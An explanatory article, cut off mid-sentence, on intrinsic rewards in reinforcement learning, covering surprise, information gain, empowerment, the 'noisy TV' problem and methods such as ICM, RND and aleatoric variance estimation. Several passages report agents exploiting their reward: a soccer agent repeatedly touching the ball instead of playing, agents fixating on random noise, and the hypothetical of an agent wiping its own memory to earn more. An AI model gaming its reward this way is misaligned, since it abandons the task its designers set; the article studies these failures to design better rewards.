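# Intrinsic Rewards for Learning Agents: Which Track the World and Which Track the Agent's Own Ignorance

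## What is an intrinsic reward, and how could it reward ignorance?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself, without needing a task to supply it. It may depend on the agent's predictions, its memory or the options open to it. Designers use intrinsic rewards mostly to make agents explore. Many are given for something that tends to accompany learning, such as a failed prediction or a change of belief. Some of these stop once the agent has learned what there is to learn, but others continue for as long as the agent is wrong, surprised or forgetful, so the agent can collect more reward by knowing less.

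### Why designers add a bonus

At each step, an agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen so far into its next action. Training changes the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers usually discount that sum by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, uses γ = 0.99 as an example. A reward of 1 then counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the shorter route gives a higher return. With γ = 0, only the next reward would matter. Discounting also keeps the return finite when the interaction has no end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is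 100 at γ = 0.99.

Learning of this kind stalls when rewards are sparse, meaning that nearly every action in nearly every situation earns zero. For example, a robot might score a point only for opening a door at the far end of a maze. Until it happens to open the door, every policy it tries scores zero, so it can't tell which are better. The simplest remedy is to take occasional random actions, but these tend to leave the agent dithering. A bonus can help by rewarding the agent along the way, for instance when it takes an action it has seldom tried in that place. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) write the total reward as a weighted sum, r = α·r_int + β·r_ext, of the intrinsic reward and the extrinsic reward, which comes with the task. When β = 0, the agent learns from intrinsic reward alone.

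A badly chosen bonus can pull an agent away from its task. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it, let go and touch it again, without trying to win. This agent cycles through states of the ball, but an intrinsic reward can also lead an agent to cycle through states of its own knowledge. Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment, which does not depend on what the agent has experienced before. In chess, for example, checkmate earns the same reward for a novice and a master, while a bonus for being surprised by the opponent's move depends on what each player has learned to expect.

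### Two kinds of uncertainty

Most intrinsic rewards need a world model, the part of the agent that predicts what it will observe after an action. This model can be as simple as a table of counts. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) simulates an agent that walks around a small grid, records how often each move from each position led to each other position, and predicts from those counts. Another agent in the paper uses a neural network to learn its world model from pixels.

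A forecast can be uncertain because the forecaster lacks information or because the outcome is random. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. They could look the word up in a dictionary (it means head), but no further information would settle the toss. Their uncertainty about the word is reducible, or epistemic, because more data would remove it, while their uncertainty about the toss is irreducible, or aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in the world.

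A reward designer cannot tell from the forecast alone which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine an agent that knows nothing about a coin's bias and treats every bias as equally likely. Its forecast for heads, averaged over the possible biases, is 1/2. An agent that knows the coin is fair also forecasts 1/2. Any reward that depends only on the forecast must therefore be the same for both agents.

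The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the set-up. In an example from the same paper, two groups of data points overlap when the learner has one measurement of each point, so it can't classify some of them with confidence. A second measurement of each point removes the overlap. The output of a computer's random-number generator is noise to an agent that sees only the digits, but an agent that can read the generator's starting seed can predict it entirely. Uncertainty is therefore irreducible only relative to a particular agent's senses and range of hypotheses.

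### Surprise, entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Four quantities from information theory recur in the formulas. With logarithms to base 2, all of them come out in bits.

The surprise of an outcome x is −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the forecast probability of x. Heads from a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise. If the forecast probability of heads is 0.9, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails carries 3.32. An outcome forecast with certainty carries 0 bits.

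Entropy is the average surprise, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]. If p is the truth and q is the forecast, the divergence is the average extra surprise caused by a wrong forecast. For example, if an agent expects a fair coin to land heads nine times in ten, its surprise averages 1.74 bits per toss, of which 1 bit is the coin's own entropy and 0.74 is the divergence. Exchanging p and q gives 0.53, so the order matters. The same formula can also measure how far an observation moved an agent's belief, by comparing the belief after the observation with the belief before it.

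Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. Suppose an agent picks a coin at random from a drawer that holds one fair coin and one with two heads, then tosses it. It gives heads a probability of 3/4, so the toss has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If it knew which coin it held, the entropy would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the other, or 0.5 bits on average. The mutual information between the toss and the type of coin is therefore 0.31 bits. The measure is symmetric, so one toss also gives the agent, on average, 0.31 bits about which coin it holds.

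### Four families of reward

Prediction-error rewards measure how far an observation is from the world model's prediction, either as surprise or as a squared difference. Information-gain rewards measure how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Learning-progress rewards measure how much the world model's predictions improve, either over time or after an update. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions can carry to its later observations.

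Empowerment differs from the other three families because it rewards influence and has no term for learning. Mantiuk and colleagues open with a child who has two new toys. One lights up whenever the child presses a button, and the other flickers at random whatever the child does. Only the toy with the button offers empowerment, but the flickering toy provides an endless supply of prediction-error reward. All four families remain in use, as *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of fruit fly behaviour, evaluates methods from each.

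### Three boxes

In an example small enough to work out the formulas by hand, an agent can press one of three boxes, and each press returns a 0 or a 1.

- Box A always returns 0, and the agent knows it.
- Box B always returns the same digit, but the agent does not know which, and gives even odds.
- Box C tosses a fresh coin at every press, and the agent knows that the coin is fair.

If the reward is surprise and the agent remembers everything it sees, Box A's 0 has probability 1 and gives a reward of −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Box B's digit has probability 1/2 at the first press, which gives 1 bit, and probability 1 after that, which gives 0 bits. Box C's digit has probability 1/2 at every press, so it gives 1 bit each time.

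| Box | First press | Each later press | Total after n presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| C | 1 bit | 1 bit | n bits |

The first press of B gives the same reward as the first press of C. After that, B gives no more reward, while C keeps giving 1 bit per press for ever, although the agent had nothing to learn from it even at the start. With γ = 0.99, pressing C for ever gives a discounted total of 100 bits. If the agent replaces one of those presses with a press of B, the total is still 100. So an agent that never finds out B's digit, the only unknown in its world, gets as much reward as an agent that does.

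*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. For an agent whose forecasts follow exactly from Bayes' rule, expected surprise has two parts. One is the information that the observation carries about the environment. The other is noise, the entropy that would remain even for an agent that knew the environment completely. For the coin from the drawer, the 0.81 bits of expected surprise consist of 0.31 bits of information about the coin and 0.5 bits of noise. Box C offers only noise. It is a simple "noisy TV", the field's name for any source of endless unpredictable observations that can hold an exploring agent's attention, as televisions did in well-known experiments.

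*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compares 14 rewards in a setup similar to the boxes. The agent has four actions, and each yields a number for it to predict. One number is constant but unknown at first, like Box B's digit. Two vary randomly around a fixed average, like Box C's. The fourth drifts slowly, unlike any of the boxes, so the agent always has something new to learn about it.

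### Three tests

The noise test asks whether a reward keeps paying when nothing is left to learn. Surprise does, at Box C, and so it fails.

A reward fails the forgetting test if it increases when the agent's knowledge gets worse while the world stays the same. Surprise fails this test as well. If the agent's record of Box B is erased, the next press gives 1 bit again, so an agent that could erase that record after every press would get reward from B as steadily as from C. If the agent wrongly comes to expect a 1 from Box C nine times in ten, its average reward there rises from 1 bit a press to 1.74, even though the box has not changed. Small choices in a formula can also matter. Linke and colleagues point out that taking the absolute value of a learning-progress measure turns it into a measure of how much the learner is changing. They warn that this needs care, because a designer probably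 does not want to reward predictions for becoming worse.

The self-made input test checks whether the agent can raise the reward by altering its senses or by setting itself puzzles. An agent rewarded for surprise does not need Box C if it has a coin to flip. It could also shuffle a pack of cards and turn them over one at a time, learning from each card a fact that it had made unknown by shuffling. The delusion box is a thought experiment about the extreme case, an agent that controls its own observations.

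All three tests concern which behaviors would increase an agent's reward, whether or not the agent discovers them in training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) likewise studies the policies that maximize an objective and sets aside the difficulty of learning them. For example, if a reward fails the forgetting test, an agent could increase it by wiping its own memory, even though the agent may never learn to do so.

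A reward can pass one test and fail another. Suppose an agent earns one point whenever a digit differs from the digit before it. This reward fails the noise test because pressing Box C earns half a point per press on average, forever. It passes the forgetting test because its formula doesn't use the world model, so damaging the model doesn't change the reward. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) starts by defining surprise as the KL divergence between the true probabilities of what happens next and the world model's probabilities. Used as a reward, this surprise passes the noise test, because the agent's forecast at Box C matches the coin and the reward is zero from the first press. It fails the forgetting test, because the reward at Box B is 1 bit while the agent doesn't know the digit, zero once it does, and 1 bit again if it forgets.

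### Formula and estimator

No agent could compute that divergence directly, because it would need the true probabilities, which it is trying to learn. The 2017 paper replaces it with two quantities that a program can compute. One is a form of learning progress, and the other is the surprise from the table above, −log₂ of the world model's probability. The divergence is the formula, meaning the quantity as defined, and each computable replacement is an estimator. Experiments can only run estimators, although mathematical proofs are often about formulas.

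Replacing the divergence with surprise changes the outcome of the noise test. Average surprise equals the divergence plus the entropy of the world, so at Box C the divergence formula gives no reward, while surprise, its estimator, gives 1 bit per press forever. In a world without randomness, the entropy is zero and the two are equal on average. That may partly explain why surprise beat other heuristics on a wide range of tasks in the paper's own experiments.

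Information gain is even harder to compute. Computing it exactly requires Bayesian inference over all the environments the agent might be in, which Elmoznino and colleagues describe as generally intractable. They also prove that no reward built from finitely many of a sequence model's predicted probabilities can equal expected information gain in every environment of a broad class. Empowerment can also be intractable to compute exactly. For their grid agent, Mantiuk and colleagues search for the action probabilities that maximize the mutual information between actions and outcomes. That search is intractable for their neural-network agent, so they assume the agent acts at random and compute the mutual information on that assumption, though this quantity is also called empowerment.

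How much reward an agent gets from noise also depends on how its predictor learns. One of the rewards that Linke and colleagues compared is the size of the change in the predictor's weights, the adjustable numbers behind its estimate. If the predictor always corrects its estimate by the same fraction of the latest error, its weights never settle on a noisy target, and the agent keeps receiving reward. If the predictor makes smaller corrections when its errors keep changing sign, the weights settle and the reward from noise shrinks, even though the reward formula is the same.

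## What happens when an agent is paid for prediction error?

In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller, the network that chooses actions, whenever an observation differs from the prediction of the agent's world model. The world model trains on the same observations, so its errors in a familiar situation usually shrink, and so does the reward. The controller then gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and turns to parts of the environment that the model can't predict yet. In its simplest form, the reward is r = ‖ŝ − s‖, the distance between the predicted observation ŝ and the actual observation s.

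Schmidhuber described the main flaw in the same year. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) warns that, in a world with some randomness, the controller will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep collecting reward there, even though its world model can't be expected to improve. Schmidhuber also saw a problem with things that are learnable but hard. An agent would do better to start with the easy parts of its environment, but the size of an error doesn't show which parts are easy. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead, an early form of learning progress.

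### Predicting features instead of pixels

Camera images make the problem worse, because so much in them is unpredictable. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict the position of every leaf, so a reward for error in predicting pixels would keep it watching, though the leaves make no difference to it. Rewarding improvement in prediction might help, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept error as the reward and changed what the agent has to predict.

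Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) computes the reward in four steps:

1. An encoder, φ, turns each observation s_t into a list of numbers called features, φ(s_t).
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step, φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), and guesses which action a_t the agent took in between. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve this guess.
3. A forward model takes φ(s_t) and the action a_t and predicts the next features, φ̂(s_{t+1}).
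4. The reward is the forward model's error, r = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖², where η sets the scale.

The forward model is the world model here, and the inverse model only shapes the features. Moving leaves carry no information about the agent's last action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. If they are missing from the features, the forward model can't make errors predicting them.

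### Imitating a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the forecast of the future altogether. Random Network Distillation (RND) uses two networks:

1. A target network, f, starts with random weights and never changes. It turns an observation x into a list of numbers, f(x).
2. A predictor network, f̂, sees the same observation and tries to produce the same numbers. It trains on the observations that the agent collects.
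3. The reward is the predictor's error, r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor's error is useful because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. The error is therefore low for familiar observations and high for new ones. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tests this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit the predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit.

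The experiment with digits suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalize well enough for the predictor to copy the target perfectly on every possible input. If it did, the reward would vanish everywhere, even in places the agent had never visited.

The same paper lists four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the lack of data is a good reason to explore. RND removes randomness from the answer, since f(x) is fixed once x is known. It also removes the capacity problem, because the designer can choose a target that the predictor can represent. It does not remove errors from imperfect training.

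### The successes of 2017 and 2018

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM on a nine-room map in VizDoom, a simulator based on the game Doom, where the only reward is for finding a vest. From a starting point 270 steps away by the best route, the standard learning algorithm A3C never learned to find the vest, but A3C with the ICM bonus scored 100%. From 350 steps away, A3C with the ICM bonus reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, while A3C alone and A3C with a version of the bonus that predicted pixels failed every time. When the experimenters replaced the bonus with random numbers, the agent never reached the goal, so adding just any reward was not enough.

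In Super Mario Bros., an agent whose only reward was curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying early would have confined it to scenes it could already predict. It did not get past a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then ran agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They withheld the score. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can do well at some games just by trying to stay alive. One group of agents used ICM's features, and another used random features, which come from an encoder with random weights that never change. Both groups were rewarded for errors in predicting the next features, so the version with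 random features is not RND. Agents with ICM's features collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%. Over most of the training period, the shares were 71% and 67%. A curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

Curious agents score well partly because designers arrange games so that progress leads to new scenes and failure leads back to the start, which the agent can already predict. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks scores points and also creates less familiar patterns of bricks. When the most novel outcome isn't the one that scores the most points, the agent pursues novelty. An agent playing both sides of Pong learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator broke down, and in a few Atari games curious agents did worse than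 random ones.

RND's best-known result came on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. PPO, another standard learning algorithm, averaged 2,497 points without a bonus and 8,152 with RND. The average human score was 4,753, and the best earlier result listed in the RND paper was 3,700. One longer run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. Even agents trained without the game's score consistently found more than half of the rooms. But RND did not teach the agent to plan far ahead. The agent has to save two keys for the last two doors to finish the level, instead of using them on easier ones, and it did so only rarely, by accident.

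Both methods now serve mainly as baselines or components. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compare a newer reward against them and describe exploration in the presence of noisy TVs as an open problem. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) adds an RND bonus to the task reward of another learning algorithm. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) trains the predictor only on an expert's behavior and uses the error to penalize a policy for departing from that behavior, rather than to reward exploration.

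### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen agents get stuck on randomness in the games of the large-scale study, so they built an environment to provoke it. They started with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, look left, look right or do nothing. Reaching the goal gave a reward of +1. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

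The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested agents with ICM's features and agents with random features, each with and without the television. The television drastically slowed learning for both, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. Later accounts sometimes say the agent switches channels forever, which overstates the original result. The paper gives learning curves for this experiment but no table of final scores, so the size of the delay is hard to state exactly.

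Two months later, the RND experiments produced an unplanned noisy TV. For comparison, Burda and colleagues built an agent that predicted the next observation's random features from the current observation and action, and otherwise kept RND's design. On Montezuma's Revenge it finished with an average of 400 points, far below PPO with no bonus. It kept walking back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, a common way to prevent memorized solutions, so near the boundary between rooms the agent could never tell whether its next step would take it across. Each crossing changed the whole screen, so each wrong guess produced a large error.

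### Remote controls and ammunition

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found another accidental noisy TV in DMLab, a simulator of three-dimensional mazes where the standard actions include firing a weapon. With a very sparse task reward, the ICM agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. With no task reward, it scored 72 on a measure of area visited, while plain PPO scored 191. Removing the weapon hardly helped, with scores of 87 and 217. From videos, Savinov and colleagues guessed that the agent was staying close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the view most.

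"Episodic Curiosity through Reachability" trains a network to judge whether two observations are within a few steps of each other, and the agent earns a bonus only when the current observation is more than a few steps from everything it remembers from the current episode. Changing the channel on a television takes one step, so the new picture is close to the old one and earns little, however surprising it is.

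To test this directly, they filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. In some conditions, a special action switched it to a random picture from a collection of 3, 10 or 30 images of animals. In another, it showed fresh static at every step, whatever the agent did. In the last, the static changed only when the agent used the special action. The agent had two minutes to reach a goal as often as possible in a maze whose layout and textures changed every episode, and it earned 10 points for each visit. They compared PPO alone, PPO with ICM, PPO with the memory bonus, and PPO with a bonus for each new patch of floor, computed from the agent's true coordinates.

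The table gives the scores for the harder version of the maze, in which the agent never starts in the same room as the goal. Each score is the mean of 30 runs, shown with its standard deviation.

| Television | PPO alone | With ICM | With memory bonus | With true coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 ± 4.3 | 11.2 ± 3.9 | 24.7 ± 2.2 | 54.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 images, agent switches | 6.5 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 13.8 ± 0.5 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |
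| 10 images, agent switches | 8.3 ± 1.8 | 4.7 ± 0.9 | 10.2 ± 0.8 | 35.9 ± 0.6 |
| 30 images, agent switches | 6.3 ± 1.8 | 4.9 ± 0.7 | 7.4 ± 0.5 | 36.3 ± 0.7 |
| Static at every step | 8.7 ± 1.9 | 6.0 ± 1.3 | 13.4 ± 0.6 | 35.5 ± 0.6 |
| Static, agent switches | 6.1 ± 1.8 | 5.7 ± 1.4 | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 35.4 ± 0.8 |

A bonus based on true coordinates doesn't depend on the screen, yet the agent that received it also lost about a third of its score. The television therefore makes the maze harder for reasons unrelated to curiosity, such as hiding a quarter of the view. Comparing ICM with PPO alone is fairer, since both agents have the same obstructed view. ICM's average is higher than PPO's without a television but lower in all five conditions with one. It is also lower in all five in the easier maze, although ICM was already slightly behind there without a television. Many of the gaps are small compared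 with the spread between runs, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single row.

### Why learned features keep the remote control

Suppose an agent with a television in view can walk, turn or press a remote control. If the television shows fresh static at every step, the picture changes whichever action the agent takes. The static doesn't help predict the action, so training ICM's encoder on that task doesn't push the encoder to represent it.

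With action-triggered noise, the picture on the noisy TV changes only when the agent presses the remote. A changed picture then reveals that the agent pressed it, so representing the picture helps the encoder guess the action. Because the encoder processes each observation separately, the simplest way for it to make a change visible is to record which picture is showing. The forward model then has to predict that record. Its input includes the button press but nothing about which picture will come next, so its error never goes away. Guessing the action removes things the agent can't influence, but it doesn't remove random results of the agent's own actions.

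Hou and colleagues measured how much attraction to noise can reduce exploration. They gave a simulated car an extra action that froze it in place and replaced its observation with random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many it visited. With a reward for prediction errors in ICM-style features, the car covered 90.9% of the bins without the extra action and 12.8% with it. Some of that loss would occur without any attraction to noise, because an agent that picks the action by accident also spends time frozen. But with Hou and colleagues' own reward, which is based on learning progress, coverage fell only from 76.5% to 67.0%, so freezing alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

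The evidence about noise that the agent can't affect is less consistent. Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the VizDoom image with white noise, and ICM still achieved a perfect score, while the version that predicted pixels struggled. In Savinov and colleagues' test with static at every step, ICM scored 6.0 and PPO alone scored 8.7. PPO's average was about the same with and without the static, so the obstructed view probably doesn't explain ICM's lower score. One possible explanation is that ICM's encoder may still represent some of the noise even though its training doesn't require it to, especially in mazes that look different every episode. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish why ICM did well in one and poorly in the other.

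The filter can also remove too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things that affect the agent but are outside its control, such as another driver's car, but training the encoder to guess the agent's action doesn't guarantee that. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues note that the features may leave out important parts of the environment that the agent can't immediately affect.

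### Why a random target helps, and when it doesn't

A television with three channels illustrates how RND differs from a forward model. Suppose each press of the remote picks a channel at random, and an encoder represents the three pictures by the numbers 0, 3 and 6. The forward model's best prediction is the average, 3. Its squared error is then 9, 0 or 9, which averages 6 per press, however long it trains.

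RND's predictor takes the current picture as input and has to reproduce the target's output for it, so it doesn't need to predict which picture will come next. After enough training it can do this for all three pictures, and the reward falls to nearly zero even though the order of the channels is still random. Likewise, a predictor that has trained on the two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge makes only a small error whichever one the agent ends up in.

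This works only if observations repeat, or resemble each other closely enough for the predictor to generalize. A screen of 200 black or white pixels can show about 10^60 patterns, so random static will practically never repeat, and the predictor has to predict the target's output for a new pattern each time. Because that output is a fixed function of the pattern, the predictor could in principle learn the target's rule for static in general. But that might take far more training than the agent ever gets, and until then the agent keeps getting rewarded for watching static.

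Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested such a case with an agent that walks around a grid of 900 cells. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, each cell shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent's world model has to predict the pattern from the cell. Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

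| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 |
| RND on the observed pattern | 6.842 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.220 |
| None (random walk) | 2.348 |

Predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore ended up with a world model no better than that guess in the half where everything was learnable. It had stopped visiting that half within the first few thousand steps. RND on the observed pattern did almost as badly.

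RND did much better when its input was the agent's position, because there are only 900 positions and the input left out the random patterns. But the experimenters had to supply that input, and an agent that learns from a camera doesn't have it. A random walk did nearly as well because the grid has no obstacles, so an agent wandering at random soon reaches the learnable half.

### Applying the noise test and the forgetting test

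Prediction error fails the noise test, as surprise did at Box C. The large-scale study defines its reward as surprise, −log p, and computes it as a squared error. The two are equivalent up to scale and a constant if the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width. Burda and colleagues point out that even an agent with a perfect model will seek the most random transitions. ICM removes some of this noise by changing the features, but it still rewards noise that the agent's actions trigger. RND stops rewarding a small set of random pictures but can keep rewarding static. Some later methods estimate the noise and subtract it, and others replace the error with the disagreement between several models.

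Prediction error also fails the forgetting test, because an agent receives more reward when its model gets worse, with or without noise. If the reward is the squared error and a forecast is off by d from the true average, the expected reward is the variance of the outcome plus d². For the television with three channels, the variance is 6, so a forecast that drifts from the true average of 3 to 5 raises the average reward from 6 to 10, although the television has not changed. When the outcome is certain, the variance is zero and the whole reward comes from the agent's mistake. Burda and colleagues add that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a restricted view of the world can trap an agent just as true randomness does.

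RND fails the test too. Resetting the predictor to its initial weights would make every familiar room rewarding again, as if it were new. The reward depends on how well the predictor has learned a particular kind of input, which can lead to odd behavior. Once the agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected the points it knew how to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's past experience, which would make the predictor less accurate on them.

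In ICM, the encoder changes as it trains, so the features that the forward model has to predict keep changing too. The model's error can therefore rise because the agent represents a room differently, even when nothing in the room is new. Random features avoid this problem because their encoder stays fixed.

An agent can also lose reward by learning to predict its environment well. Pathak and colleagues took an agent trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and ran it on the third, where it covered an average distance of 319. They then trained it further on the third level, with curiosity as its only reward, and the average fell to 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict much of what came before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.

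None of these agents had an action for erasing its own memory, and training kept reducing the errors they sought out. An agent can still influence what its model retains, because its actions determine which data the model trains on. Bhaskara and Wang point out that a reward computed only from the current step does not reflect predictions that get worse elsewhere. If training in one room makes a network worse at predicting another, the agent receives no penalty, and it earns new reward when it returns to the other room.

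## Can the noise be estimated and subtracted?

At the three-channel television, the average squared error is the variance, 6, plus the square of the model's mistake. If a designer knew the variance and subtracted it from every squared error, an agent with the best possible forecast, 3, would get a reward of 3, −6 or 3 per press, depending on the channel. The average is zero, so this reward would pass the noise test, but it would still fail the forgetting test. If the forecast drifted from 3 to 5, the average reward would rise from 0 to 4, because subtracting the variance leaves the square of the model's mistake.

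An agent has to estimate the noise variance from the same observations that train its world model. One method predicts the variance directly, another has the agent explain each outcome after seeing it, and a third predicts how large the error will be when training ends.

### Predicting the variance

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, give the world model two outputs. One predicts the mean of each pixel in the next observation, and the other predicts its variance. They call the result an aleatoric mapping agent (AMA). Its reward is

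r = ‖s_{t+1} − μ̂_{t+1}‖² − η·Σσ̂²_{t+1},

where μ̂ is the predicted mean, Σσ̂² is the sum of the predicted variances, and η sets how much of that sum to subtract. Both predictions depend on the action, so the predicted variance can be high for pressing the remote control and low for walking. The method can therefore handle action-triggered noise, at least in principle.

The network learns to predict the variance without target values, by minimizing (s − μ̂)²/σ̂² + λ·log σ̂² for each pixel. A larger predicted variance shrinks the first term but raises the second. If the squared error averages v, the sum is smallest at σ̂² = v/λ, so the predicted variance is v when λ = 1 and ten times v when λ = 0.1. A fully trained agent would thus subtract η/λ times its average squared error.

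This calculation also shows a problem, because v is the average squared error whatever its cause. Suppose the agent faces a picture that never changes but takes a long time to learn. If the network learns how large its errors are before it learns the picture, it will treat those errors as noise, and the agent will no longer be rewarded for looking at the picture. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to subtract only the noise. They add that the predicted variance may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an explorer needs it most.

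The first test of the AMA reward did not involve an agent. A network had to predict the second image in a pair from the first. A handwritten 0 was followed by the same image again, and a 1 by an image of a random digit from 2 to 9. Ordinary prediction error stayed much larger for the random pairs, while the AMA reward became about equal for both kinds.

They then gave agents a television, an extra action that produced random observations. In MiniGrid, a simulator of small rooms connected by doors, this action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. In Super Mario Bros., it replaced the next frame with a random photograph. The table shows AMA's results at different settings, ordered by η/λ. The MiniGrid scores are the number of new states that one of 16 parallel copies of the agent visited, and the Mario scores are the greatest distance reached.

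| Game | η | λ | η/λ | Without TV | With TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 115 | 107 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 1 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | 2 | 616 | 715 |
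| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 598 | 641 |

In Mario, the agent with a television got furthest when η/λ was 1, the value at which the subtraction should cancel the noise exactly. The same ratio failed in MiniGrid, where the television cut the state count from 85 to 5. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that MiniGrid's sparse observations made the network less likely to predict variance, and they lowered λ to compensate. The scores are reported without any measure of spread, so small differences between them mean little. But the Mario setting that scored highest without a television, at 1,092, scored lowest with one, so a designer who tuned the agent without noise would have chosen the setting most vulnerable to it.

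With the settings Mavor-Parker and colleagues chose for their main comparison, AMA got much further in Mario with the television than ICM, RND or plain pixel prediction. It was also the only method that kept working when the television showed random static instead of photographs. Without a television, ICM and RND did better than AMA, which still predicts pixels.

In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a car through mazes and robs banks. The game has a built-in noisy TV, because the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An ICM agent with no task reward learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. In an earlier version of the work, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found that the trapped agent's score rose as it covered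 less of the maze, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Adding the variance prediction to ICM made the agent cover more of the maze but score less.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) measure how well the agent can explain an outcome after seeing it, instead of estimating the size of the noise. Their example is a bet that a hidden die will show a six. A player who loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed some number from one to five. Given that fact, a player who knows the rules can say that the bet had to lose, while one who doesn't know them can't, and still has something to learn from betting.

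The method rests on a causal model of each step,

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, z_{t+1}),

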